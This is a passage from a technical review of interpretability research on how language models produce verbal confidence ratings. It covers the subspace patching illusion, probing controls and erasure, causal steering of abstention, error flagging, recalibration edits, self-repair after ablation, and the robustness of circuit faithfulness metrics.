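| *a* alone | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Patching along the sum of *b* and *d* has exactly the same effect on the output as patching *a*, the unit the network actually uses. The patch works because the sum combines *b*, which differs between the prompts, with *d*, which can change the output. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like *b* causally disconnected and one like *d* dormant.

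MLPs provide many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP turns the activations of 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers for the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the sentences about John and Mary, where the model must track whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search, an existing method that adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as intended. They applied it to the MLP in layer 8, which earlier research had found contributes almost nothing to this task, and to the residual stream after the same layer.

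| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The percentages show how much of the logit difference between the two names each patch removes, and a value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. In the MLP, patching the direction removes nearly half of the difference. Most of that effect disappears without the part of the direction that later layers can't read, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. Every component that contributes to the last position must write to the residual stream there, so no earlier signal can bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues consider such patches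 less prone to the illusion.

They also checked the residual stream direction against the attention heads that use it. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects which name those heads select was 0.78, far above the about 0.03 they expected for random vectors. A high cosine like this is much more informative than a low one.

The search found an effective direction even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers. A search of an MLP in Qwen for a direction that turns 90 into 40 is therefore likely to find one, whether or not that MLP normally affects confidence.

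### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, directions like the sum of *b* and *d* are facts about how a network represents information. They argue that activations normally vary in directions that later layers don't read, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part, and removing that part will weaken the direction.

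They support this with a toy network whose weights match those of *a*, *b* and *d*. In that network the output depends on *a* + 2*d*, so unit *a*'s direction splits into a part the output reads and a part it doesn't:

$$(1, 0, 0) = (0.2,\ 0,\ 0.4) + (0.8,\ 0,\ -0.4)$$

Patching *a* from 1 to −1 changes the output by −2. Patching only along the first part, as Wu and colleagues calculate it, changes the output by −0.4, or 20% as much. By this standard, *a* would count as illusory, although it is the only unit the network uses.

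The 20% depends on leaving the first part at its original length of about 0.45. The formula for a patch along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and after rescaling, the patch produces the full change of −2. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code does rescale the parts and expect this to make the problem worse, but in this example it removes the problem. Unfortunately, the sum of *b* and *d* then passes too. The toy's output is a single number that depends on only one direction, so every direction that can move it has the same readable part after rescaling.

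The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones when applied to the whole hidden layer of such a small network. It can when applied to the MLP with *b* and *d* alone, because the readable part is then *d*, which is 0 in both prompts. Makelov and colleagues say the labels are somewhat artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden layer can turn the illusory direction into the faithful one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components.

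Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They report rates around 85% in their own work on another model and interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so a component is important if patching it removes about half of the logit difference, even if the top token rarely changes. They also found directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL that changed which fact the model recalled, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. That effect vanished without the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

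For tracing confidence, the result of the whole-activation patch matters more than the disagreement over the word. The sum of *b* and *d* is as good a direction as any for controlling ratings, but an MLP whose complete activation can be swapped without effect is a poor candidate for the source of the 90 for "architect". The MLP could in principle contain two signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

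### Control tasks and erasure

A probe can also succeed on its training examples by overfitting. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. In *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse list this among their reasons for not treating probes as evidence of understanding. Kumaran and colleagues had 3,000 questions, and each probe they trained on Gemma's activations had 5,376 weights, one for each number in the residual stream. They guarded against overfitting by penalising large weights and scoring each probe on questions left out of its training.

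A probe can do well on left-out questions by learning which subjects tend to go with high confidence. A control task tests for this. One assigns each subject a random label, say "confident" for Feilden and "unsure" for the Eiffel Tower, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels on new questions about the same subjects. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising the subjects and memorising their labels. If the real probe reaches 85% accuracy and the control probe 80%, memorisation could account for most of the result. If the control probe reaches only 55%, the activations probably hold the information in a form that is easy to read. Unit *b* would still pass this test because it carries information about confidence, and the test doesn't measure whether the model uses that information.

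Erasing the information addresses that question. To erase a direction *v* of length 1, one subtracts the activation's component along it and lets the model continue:

$$h_{\text{erased}} = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Erasing *b* leaves the invented network's output unchanged, and erasing *a* sets it to 0. In a real model, a single direction rarely holds all the information, so researchers train a new probe on what remains, erase its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. Elazar and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as amnesic probing. Jin and Harrasse cite it for the finding that probes can detect information a model doesn't use.

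Complete erasure tests whether the model uses the information at a given layer, rather than whether it uses one particular direction. In the invented network, erasing everything a probe can find about confidence removes both *a* and *b*. The output falls to 0, which shows that the network uses the information but doesn't show that it uses *b*. Erasing many directions can also do general damage, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of erasing an equal number of random directions.

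Miao and Ungar ran a similar removal test. They erased ten directions from Qwen's activations and measured how well a new probe could predict accuracy or verbal confidence from what remained. But they didn't let the model continue from the erased activations and write a rating, which could have shown whether Qwen needs those directions to produce one.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares the parts of a network that produce a probe's output with those that produce the next token. It builds attribution graphs by tracing back from a concept direction as well as from the model's output. For instance, when a prompt quotes an insult from a harassment report, a model may continue with "removed" while a probe detects toxic language. Jin and Harrasse report that ablating features found only in the probe's graph made the probe's score collapse but almost never changed the next token, while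 ablating features found only in the token's graph always changed the token but not the probe's score.

This clearly shows that a probe can have its own causes without affecting the output, but it doesn't show that the two graphs are separate as a whole. The researchers chose features that appeared in only one graph, which makes a clean split likely, and features in both graphs may matter just as much. The concepts also didn't include confidence.

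### Causal variables under distribution shift

If a probe reads something that merely accompanies correct answers, it may fail when the questions change. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether variables the model uses to produce its answer predict correctness more reliably. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. In one, the prompt gives a price range and asks whether an item's price falls within it, so the model has to check the price against both the lower and upper limits.

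Their best method, counterfactual simulation, predicts whether the model's answer to a new prompt is right:

1. Use distributed alignment search to find the part of the residual stream that holds an intermediate variable, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and save its activation in that part.
3. Copy this activation into several other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
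4. Check how often the model's answers to those prompts change in the way the variable implies.

If the copied activation works in other prompts, the model has probably computed the variable properly, and its answer to the new prompt is likely to be right. The method needs no examples of wrong answers. The researchers compared it with token probabilities and ordinary correctness probes, and set up all of them on standard prompts. They then altered the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the task but lowered the model's accuracy. The table shows the AUROC for four of the ten alterations.

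| Task and alteration | Token probabilities | Probe at the last prompt token | Probe at the causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| John and Mary, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Facts about entities, different examples in the prompt | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

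Before the currency changed, the probe at the last prompt token had an AUROC of 0.955, higher than the 0.907 of counterfactual simulation. After the change, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627, which shows that a probe's high accuracy may not hold when the prompts change. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten alterations, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

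That comparison changes both the method and the location it reads from. The two probe columns differ only in location, so comparing them isolates its effect. Moving the probe to the causal variable raised its AUROC for six of the ten alterations and made almost no difference for the other four. The location therefore helps on its own, but much of the gain on the price task and the John and Mary sentences comes from running the simulation.

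On unaltered MMLU questions, however, token probabilities did slightly better than any causal method (0.810). Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little is known about how the model solves such varied questions. Another of their methods, which measures how clearly a causal variable takes one of its usual values, often did worse than an ordinary probe. They also found representations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but barely predicted whether it was right. The model probably computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

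Huang and colleagues' causal variables help produce the answer, whereas tracing verbal confidence identifies what produces the rating. If a direction raises Qwen's rating to 90 for both the wrong answer "architect" and correct answers, it causes the rating but doesn't help detect errors. A signal that predicts errors on new kinds of questions is more likely to come from the computation of the answer, and an ordinary probe may find it only by chance.

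### The tests in order

The tests below run from the weakest claim to the strongest. Each assumes that the direction has passed the ones before it.

1. The probe predicts confidence on new questions and clearly outperforms a probe trained on a control task. One may then say that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. The token after the newline in Gemma shows how little this implies about the rating.

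2. Steering along the direction moves the rating, and random vectors of the same length don't. Later layers can then respond to the direction. Miao and Ungar demonstrated the movement but didn't report a comparison with random vectors.

3. Patching along the direction with values from real prompts moves the rating towards that of the source prompt. The differences that normally occur along the direction are then large enough to matter, provided that the patch hasn't activated a dormant direction.

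4. The effect survives when one removes the part that later layers can't read, and patching the whole activation has a similar effect. This makes the subspace illusion unlikely. The newline in Gemma passes the second half, because the swap between questions copied its whole vector, but that result supports the position and not any single direction within it.

5. Erasing the direction changes the ratings more than erasing random directions does. One may then say that the model depends on the direction for these prompts. Failing this test is less informative, since another copy of the signal may have taken over.

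6. Researchers can name the components that write to the direction and those that read from it, and blocking either group has the expected effect. The direction then counts as a step in a circuit. Makelov and colleagues identified both groups for their residual stream direction in GPT-2, but Kumaran and colleagues leave the heads that read Gemma's newline to future work.

7. The same interventions work with other questions, other wordings of the request and cases in which the rating was justified. Only then may one describe the direction as part of how the model produces its confidence in general. If it also predicts errors on altered prompts, it is useful for judging the answers, which none of the earlier tests can establish.

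## Testing whether the model acts on the traced signal

The components that raise the rating for "architect" to 90 may affect only that rating. Editing them could lower it to 20 while the model still presents "architect" as a fact, because other components might control whether it answers. The features for unknown names in Gemma 2 suggested such a split, since they strongly affected refusals but barely changed the model's reports about its own knowledge. Tests therefore also have to cover behaviour, such as whether the model withholds an answer, flags it as wrong or revises it when the signal changes.

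### An option to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to withhold an answer. They converted 1,000 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark to multiple choice and ran a four-phase experiment.

| Phase | What the model could do | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose one of four options | Nothing |
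| 2 | Choose an option or abstain by writing "5" | Nothing |
| 3 | The same as in phase 2 | The model's activations |
| 4 | The same, but with an instruction to abstain below a stated confidence | The stated confidence, from 0% to 100% |

Phase 1 measures confidence in a way that the option to abstain can't have influenced. The researchers used the probability of the answer after dividing all logits by a constant, chosen to minimise the calibration error on other questions. In a separate run, they also asked the model to state its confidence.

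In phase 2, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all questions in phase 1. To find the confidence at which a model starts to answer, the researchers fitted the probability of abstaining:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)$$

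Here *C* is the confidence from phase 1, *D* is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fitted threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer and abstain. The researchers put it at 77% for GPT-4o and 38.4% for Gemma 3 27B. The GPT-4o figure depends on which other predictors are in the fit. With confidence alone, the coefficients are 2.746 and −4.871, which gives a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or 56%.

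Neither figure marks a sharp boundary. Near the threshold, ten more points of confidence lowered GPT-4o's probability of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence still predicted abstention far better than the difficulty of the question, its wording or how easily one could look up the answer. Verbal confidence improved the prediction further in all four models, even though it was worse than the answer probability at telling right answers from wrong ones. (The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time.)

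Phase 4 tested whether models can apply a threshold they are given. For GPT-4o, the instructed threshold at which it was equally likely to answer and abstain followed roughly this rule, in percent:

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a *T₅₀* equal to *C*. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's *T₅₀* was only 46%, so it abstained on many questions that the instruction told it to answer. Below about 54% confidence, it was more likely to abstain than to answer even with a threshold of zero. GPT-4o evidently responded to both its confidence and the instructed threshold, but didn't compare them correctly.

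Gemma hardly ever abstained under the same prompt until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's response to instructed thresholds therefore depends heavily on the prompt's wording, and the main result for Gemma comes from a prompt selected for producing abstention.

### Steering the decision

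Phases 1, 2 and 4 show only that confidence predicts abstention. In phase 3, the researchers changed the activations directly, which required an open model, so they used Gemma 3 27B. They intervened at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes a digit from 1 to 5. When the model could not abstain, a probe at this position accounted for 39% of the variance in verbal confidence and 58% of the variance in the answer probability. A probe at the last token of the question, before the answer options, accounted for almost none, so the signal seems to form as the model processes the options.

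For each question that Gemma answered correctly in phase 2, the researchers computed a margin between the most likely option and the option to abstain:

$$m = \max_{i \le 4} C_i - C_5$$

The steering vector was the average activation for 25 questions with a large margin minus the average for 25 with a small margin. On 500 other questions, the vector was scaled to at most 6% of the residual stream's norm and either added to the stream or subtracted from it.

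Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without steering. Averaged over layers 30–40, the strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence push to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence push, as expected if the model was also answering questions it was less sure about. A small intervention therefore greatly changed how often Gemma abstained, but it is less clear that it did so by changing the model's confidence.

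### Confidence or the digit 5

The margin grows when the best option stands out, but it also grows when the digit 5 becomes less likely. In the large-margin group, the best option had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the small-margin group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. The vector could therefore represent confidence in an answer, a reluctance to write 5, or both.

The researchers balanced the two groups so that each contained similar numbers of the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4. This keeps the vector from favouring one of these digits, but it can't remove a preference for all four over 5. They also note that steering worked best in the middle layers, well before the logits. But a tendency to abstain could also form there, so the location doesn't show which explanation is right.

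They then ran a mediation analysis with two intermediate steps, or mediators. The first was the change in the margin, which they interpret as a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options, and it accounted for 67.1% of the effect of steering. The second was a change in policy, meaning how often Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence in its best option, and it accounted for 26.2%. They conclude that steering works mainly through confidence.

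The analysis can't establish this, because its first mediator, the margin, is the decision to abstain measured on a continuous scale, not a separate step between steering and abstaining. Gemma always wrote the most likely digit, so it abstained exactly when 5 was more likely than every real option, which is when the margin is negative. Anything that stops Gemma from abstaining therefore has to raise the margin, whatever the mechanism.

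A small calculation shows the problem. The first row below uses Gemma's average probabilities without steering, and the other two describe invented interventions.

| Intervention | Best option | Other three options | Abstain | Rise in margin | Best option's share among the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 | | 0.49 |
| Makes only the digit 5 less likely | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
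| Makes only the best option more likely | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Both interventions raise the margin equally, so the mediation analysis would attribute both increases to confidence. But the last column shows that only the second changes how confident the model is in its choice among the four options. Kumaran and colleagues rescale the probabilities as in that column to compare phases 1 and 2. The same calculation on the steered runs would show how much of the effect was a change in confidence.

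### Commitment and correctness

A vector built before the model has the option to abstain would also avoid the problem. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used such a vector in Gemma 4 31B. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told what would follow. It then saw its answer again and either committed to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or replaced it with "I don't know".

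Kumaran built a verbal confidence vector by averaging the activations right after the answer for the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence, then subtracting the average for the 100 with the lowest. Kumaran built a second vector in the same way from answer probability. The two overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48, so Kumaran removed from each the part it shared with the other. Adding what remained of the verbal confidence vector at the end of the later prompt still changed whether the model abstained. Pushing towards low confidence raised abstention above its usual level of about 15%, while pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained rarely. What remained of the answer probability vector also changed the decision.

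The verbal confidence vector can't contain a preference for an abstain option that the model had not yet seen, so this is better evidence that confidence affects behaviour. But in Gemma 3 27B, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, and Kumaran did not try to separate them there, so the earlier fall in abstention from 66.5% to 7.0% could still come partly from the digit 5.

Kumaran's main question was whether verbal confidence tracks correctness as well as it tracks the model's own later decision. He computed two AUROCs from the same ratings, one for predicting whether the model would commit to the answer and one for predicting whether the answer was right. The first was higher in almost every test, and the difference averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. In four models that write out their reasoning, including Kimi K2 Think and Gemini Flash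 3, it was higher in 15 of 16 cases. The difference was close to zero when he used the answer probability instead of the ratings.

The numbers fit two explanations. A rating of 90 might mean "I will stand by this" rather than "this is probably right", but it could also, more simply, be an inaccurate estimate of correctness. Suppose a model's internal assessment of an answer equals the real evidence for it plus some error, and both the rating and the decision depend on this assessment. If two answers each have evidence of 50 but errors of +20 and −20, the model rates them 70 and 30 and commits only to the first. Its ratings predict its decisions perfectly but don't indicate which answer is more likely to be right, even though they are estimates of correctness.

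To rule this out, Kumaran used a linear regression to remove the part of each rating that was predictable from the answer probability. In the four models without written reasoning, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for predicting commitment and 0.49 for predicting correctness. Kumaran argues that if ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder should predict neither. But in the example above, the remainder is the error, and it predicts the decision because the decision depends on the same faulty assessment.

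In some cases, the remainder tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, with an AUROC for correctness as low as 0.40. Kumaran takes this as evidence that the ratings contain something other than an estimate of correctness. But the subtraction alone could produce this reversal. If the ratings and the answer probability share an error, such as both being too high for familiar names, the regression removes more of the real evidence than the rating contained.

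The result is still useful for tracing because, if the rating and the decision share errors that the answer probability doesn't explain, they probably draw on the same internal assessment, however accurate it is. Gemma 4's activations fit this view. A probe on the activations right after the answer, before the model had seen the request for a decision, predicted that decision with an AUROC of 0.94. At the last token of the question, the AUROC was only 0.68, so most of the signal depends on the answer.

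A second probe after the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. This is much lower than the 0.94 for predicting the model's decision, but the two targets have different limits. The model computes its decision from its own activations, so a good enough probe could predict it almost perfectly. Correctness also depends on facts the model may not know, and no probe can find those in its activations.

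### Flagging and fixing errors

The error-detection study by Kumaran and colleagues also concerns a decision about a finished answer. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and had it write Y or N for whether the answer was correct. They then showed it this verdict and had it answer the question again. Gemma marked 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second.

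The researchers trained a probe on layer 30 activations at the post-answer newline, which comes before the request for a verdict, to predict Gemma's verdict. Among wrong answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for verbal confidence and answer probability combined. Because all of these answers are wrong, the AUROC measures how well the probe predicts which errors Gemma will flag, not how well it detects errors. Part of the probe's advantage may arise because its activations come from the same run as the verdict, while the other two signals come from an earlier run.

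A probe for whether Gemma could fix an error did much worse. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe predicted which new answers were right with an AUROC of 0.614. The behavioural signals together reached 0.475, no better than chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe reached 0.679 and the behavioural signals 0.575.

The probe did better on a task in which Gemma judged how two sentences relate, with an AUROC of 0.862. But probes trained on one task were close to chance on the other, at 0.547 and 0.477, so they don't seem to detect a general signal that the model can do better. The probe for the verdict carried over better, at least in one direction. When trained on the sentence task, it predicted verdicts on wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.897.

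Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged but only 27% of those it had accepted. The last prompt included the verdict in plain text, so Gemma could have revised the flagged answers because of that text rather than an internal signal.

The verdict itself is a better test, and the researchers intervened on it in 1,000 trials. They measured the result with *d′*, which compares how often the model accepts right and wrong answers after converting both rates to standard deviations of a normal distribution. A value of 0 means the verdict is unrelated to correctness.

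| Answer in the prompt | Further intervention | Layer | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | | 1.17 |
| Replaced with average embeddings | None | | 0.09 |
| Replaced with average embeddings | Last answer token restored | 15 | 1.23 |
| Replaced with average embeddings | Newline restored | 30 | 0.89 |
| Replaced with average embeddings | Last prompt token restored | 35 | 1.25 |
| Intact | Newline ablated | 27 | within 0.07 of normal |
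| Intact | Last answer token ablated | 27 | 0.82 |
| Intact | Both ablated | 27 | 0.31 |

Restoring the newline recovered 74% [(0.89 − 0.09)/(1.17 − 0.09)] of the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the next token recovered none of it, although a probe could decode the verdict there. The ablations show the redundancy mentioned earlier, since the model can use the newline but doesn't depend on it while the answer is intact.

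These experiments are ambiguous in the same way as the restored ratings, because restoring the newline may also restore the answer's content. Swapping newlines between questions resolved much of this ambiguity for ratings and would be the natural next test here.

The researchers also had Gemma judge its own wrong answers alongside wrong answers from other sources, all labelled as a candidate's. Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible alternatives written by GPT-4o, and 2% of unrelated answers. Because the label was always the same, the higher acceptance rate for Gemma's own answers must have a cause other than a label identifying them as its own. The simplest explanation is that Gemma gave those answers because it rated them as plausible, and it rates them the same way when it checks them.

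### Recalibration by editing the components

If a trace has found the components that inflate a model's confidence ratings, turning them down should improve calibration, including on questions the trace didn't use. To test this, Zhao and colleagues edited the outputs of each model's ten highest-scoring components at the last position of the prompt. In mean ablation, they replaced each component's output with its average over prompts that contained the true answer. In steering, they subtracted part of the average difference in output between the original prompts and those with the true answer. They took these averages from cases in which the true answer had sharply lowered the rating, then applied the edits to every question, including those the model had answered correctly.

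In addition to the calibration error, they report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *c* is the rating as a fraction, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A rating of 90% adds 0.81 if the answer is wrong and 0.01 if it is right, so a lower score is better. Unlike the calibration error, the Brier score also gets worse when ratings fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. A forecaster who always states the overall accuracy *a* has a calibration error of 0 but a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*).

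Mean ablation lowered Llama's calibration error on PopQA from 0.570 to 0.018, a reduction of 97%. Judging this result requires knowing the model's accuracy. Before ablation, its ratings averaged about 77%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error was its average rating minus its accuracy, so its accuracy was about 20%. A constant rating of 20% would then have a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

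| Ratings for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| 20% for every answer (calculated) | 0 | 0.160 |

After mean ablation, Llama's ratings were about as good as a constant rating of 20. Nearly all of the improvement could therefore come from lower ratings overall, without the model getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This might be expected, since ablation gives the ten components the same output for every question and so removes much of what could make the ratings differ.

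Steering at strength 0.5 gave a higher calibration error than ablation but a better Brier score, 0.146, so the steered ratings must still have distinguished correct from incorrect answers to some extent. At strength 0.8, the Brier score was no longer better than ablation's. Comparing AUROC before and after steering would show whether steering improved discrimination or only preserved what the original ratings had. Zhao and colleagues instead evaluate the edits by calibration error, Brier score and reliability curves, which plot accuracy against confidence.

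A much cruder correction does nearly as well. Subtracting the average error from every rating lowers the Brier score by the square of that error. For Llama on PopQA, subtracting 57 points gives 0.495 − 0.570², or 0.170. If Qwen2.5-3B was also overconfident throughout on MMLU, subtracting 28 points gives 0.310 − 0.281², or 0.231, which is better than the 0.263 it reached at the best steering strength.

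Zhao and colleagues also compare their edits with Platt scaling, a standard correction that doesn't change the network. It uses the known answers to half of the questions to fit a logistic curve from the rating to the probability of being right. On the other half, Llama's calibration error on PopQA was 0.008 after scaling. Platt scaling beat both edits in all four comparisons they report, even though they had picked the steering strength that worked best on the evaluation data. They present the edits as a complement to such methods and don't claim the best calibration. Platt scaling keeps the order of the ratings as long as higher ratings go with higher accuracy, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

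The edits show that these components help set ratings on ordinary questions, including questions not used in the trace. They don't show that anything besides the rating depends on the components. One could test this by ablating the components and then offering the model a chance to withdraw its answer. If the rating for "architect" fell to 20 but the model withdrew such answers no more often than before, the components would affect only the rating.

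Miao and Ungar's recalibration method adjusts each rating separately. A probe estimates the model's accuracy from its activations, and steering along the direction for verbal confidence moves the rating towards that estimate. If the probe gave 0.2 for "architect", the method would lower the rating of 90 sharply, but it would leave a rating of 90 unchanged where the probe gave 0.9. This can change the order of the ratings and so improve the AUROC, which subtracting a constant cannot do.

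However, the new information in those ratings comes from the probe, and one could show the probe's output to the user directly. The method also creates a link between the accuracy signal and the rating that Miao and Ungar say the model mostly lacks. Better ratings after such an edit show that the accuracy signal is good enough to use, but they aren't evidence that the model uses it without intervention.

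## How a trace can mislead and how to notice

An ablation can be run correctly and still lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a researcher ablates MLP 30 in Qwen2.5-3B. If the rating for "architect" stays at 90, the layer may still play a part in the rating. If the rating falls to 50, the layer may not be what makes the model confident.

### Backup after an ablation

Ablation can understate a component's importance because the rest of the network often changes its behavior to compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the logit of the model's top token. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made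 the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that had contributed 5 units would appear to have contributed only 1.5.

The MLPs reduce the effect of ablating a head because they stop counteracting it, not because they really take over its role. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

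Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test with single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct}$$

where the direct effect is what the head itself adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3. For the same head, the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the logit even rose after the ablation.

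Some of the repair came from the final normalisation, by the reverse of what entropy neurons do. Ablation usually shortens the residual stream vector, which enlarges every remaining logit:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Here *S* and *S′* are the scale before and after the ablation. With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Logit differences are affected less because they are usually smaller than the logits themselves. For a two-set difference of 6, the same ratio restores only 0.12. By a rough estimate, the normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation during the ablation and avoiding replacement with zeros, which disturbs the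 scale most.

More recent work found that later layers counteract earlier ones even when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, and the cosine similarity of their contributions was typically between −0.15 and −0.3. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer counteract it more strongly, while removing it often made the next layer add something in the missing direction instead.

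The correction was frequent at line breaks. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline token had an average of 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers in clear opposition, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". A probe at the post-answer newline might therefore read a signal that the next layer removes, and that layer might also partly cancel a steering vector added there. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this could be why steering often has to be strong, but they didn't test it. One can check for this by measuring how much of the signal or the added vector remains a few layers later.

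Backup is likely when a component has a large direct effect but ablating it barely changes the output. Ablating it together with the components that became more active tests for this. If they back each other up, the joint loss will exceed the sum of the separate losses, as in the toy circuit where either head suffices. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen, so backup among the top ten components was not the main pattern. Components outside the ten could still have compensated for some of them. For MLP 35, which is in the last layer, only the normalisation could have done so.

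### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) rescored a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, the one for the sentences about John and Mary. The original paper reported that this circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied how they ablated the rest of the model. They ablated whole components or single connections, replaced activations with averages or with activations from another prompt, and did so at every token or only at the tokens specified in the circuit's description. Depending on the combination, the score rose above 100% or fell below 0%.

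Even the order of the arithmetic matters. These invented values show the two-set difference for three prompts:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 400% |

Dividing the circuit's total by the model's total gives 16/18.5, or 86%. Averaging the three shares gives 185%, because the third prompt's denominator is tiny. In the John and Mary circuit, averaging the shares also gave much higher scores than dividing the totals, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a respectable average but fit few individual prompts, so Miller and colleagues want researchers to look at the worst cases as well.

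Miller and colleagues also argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit performs. Their evidence comes from tiny transformers whose weights implement known programs. One program computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. It has a connection that carries only the position of each token. Replacing this connection's value with zero breaks the program, but swapping in the value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same for every input. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Three search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once "correct" was defined by the same ablation that the searches used.

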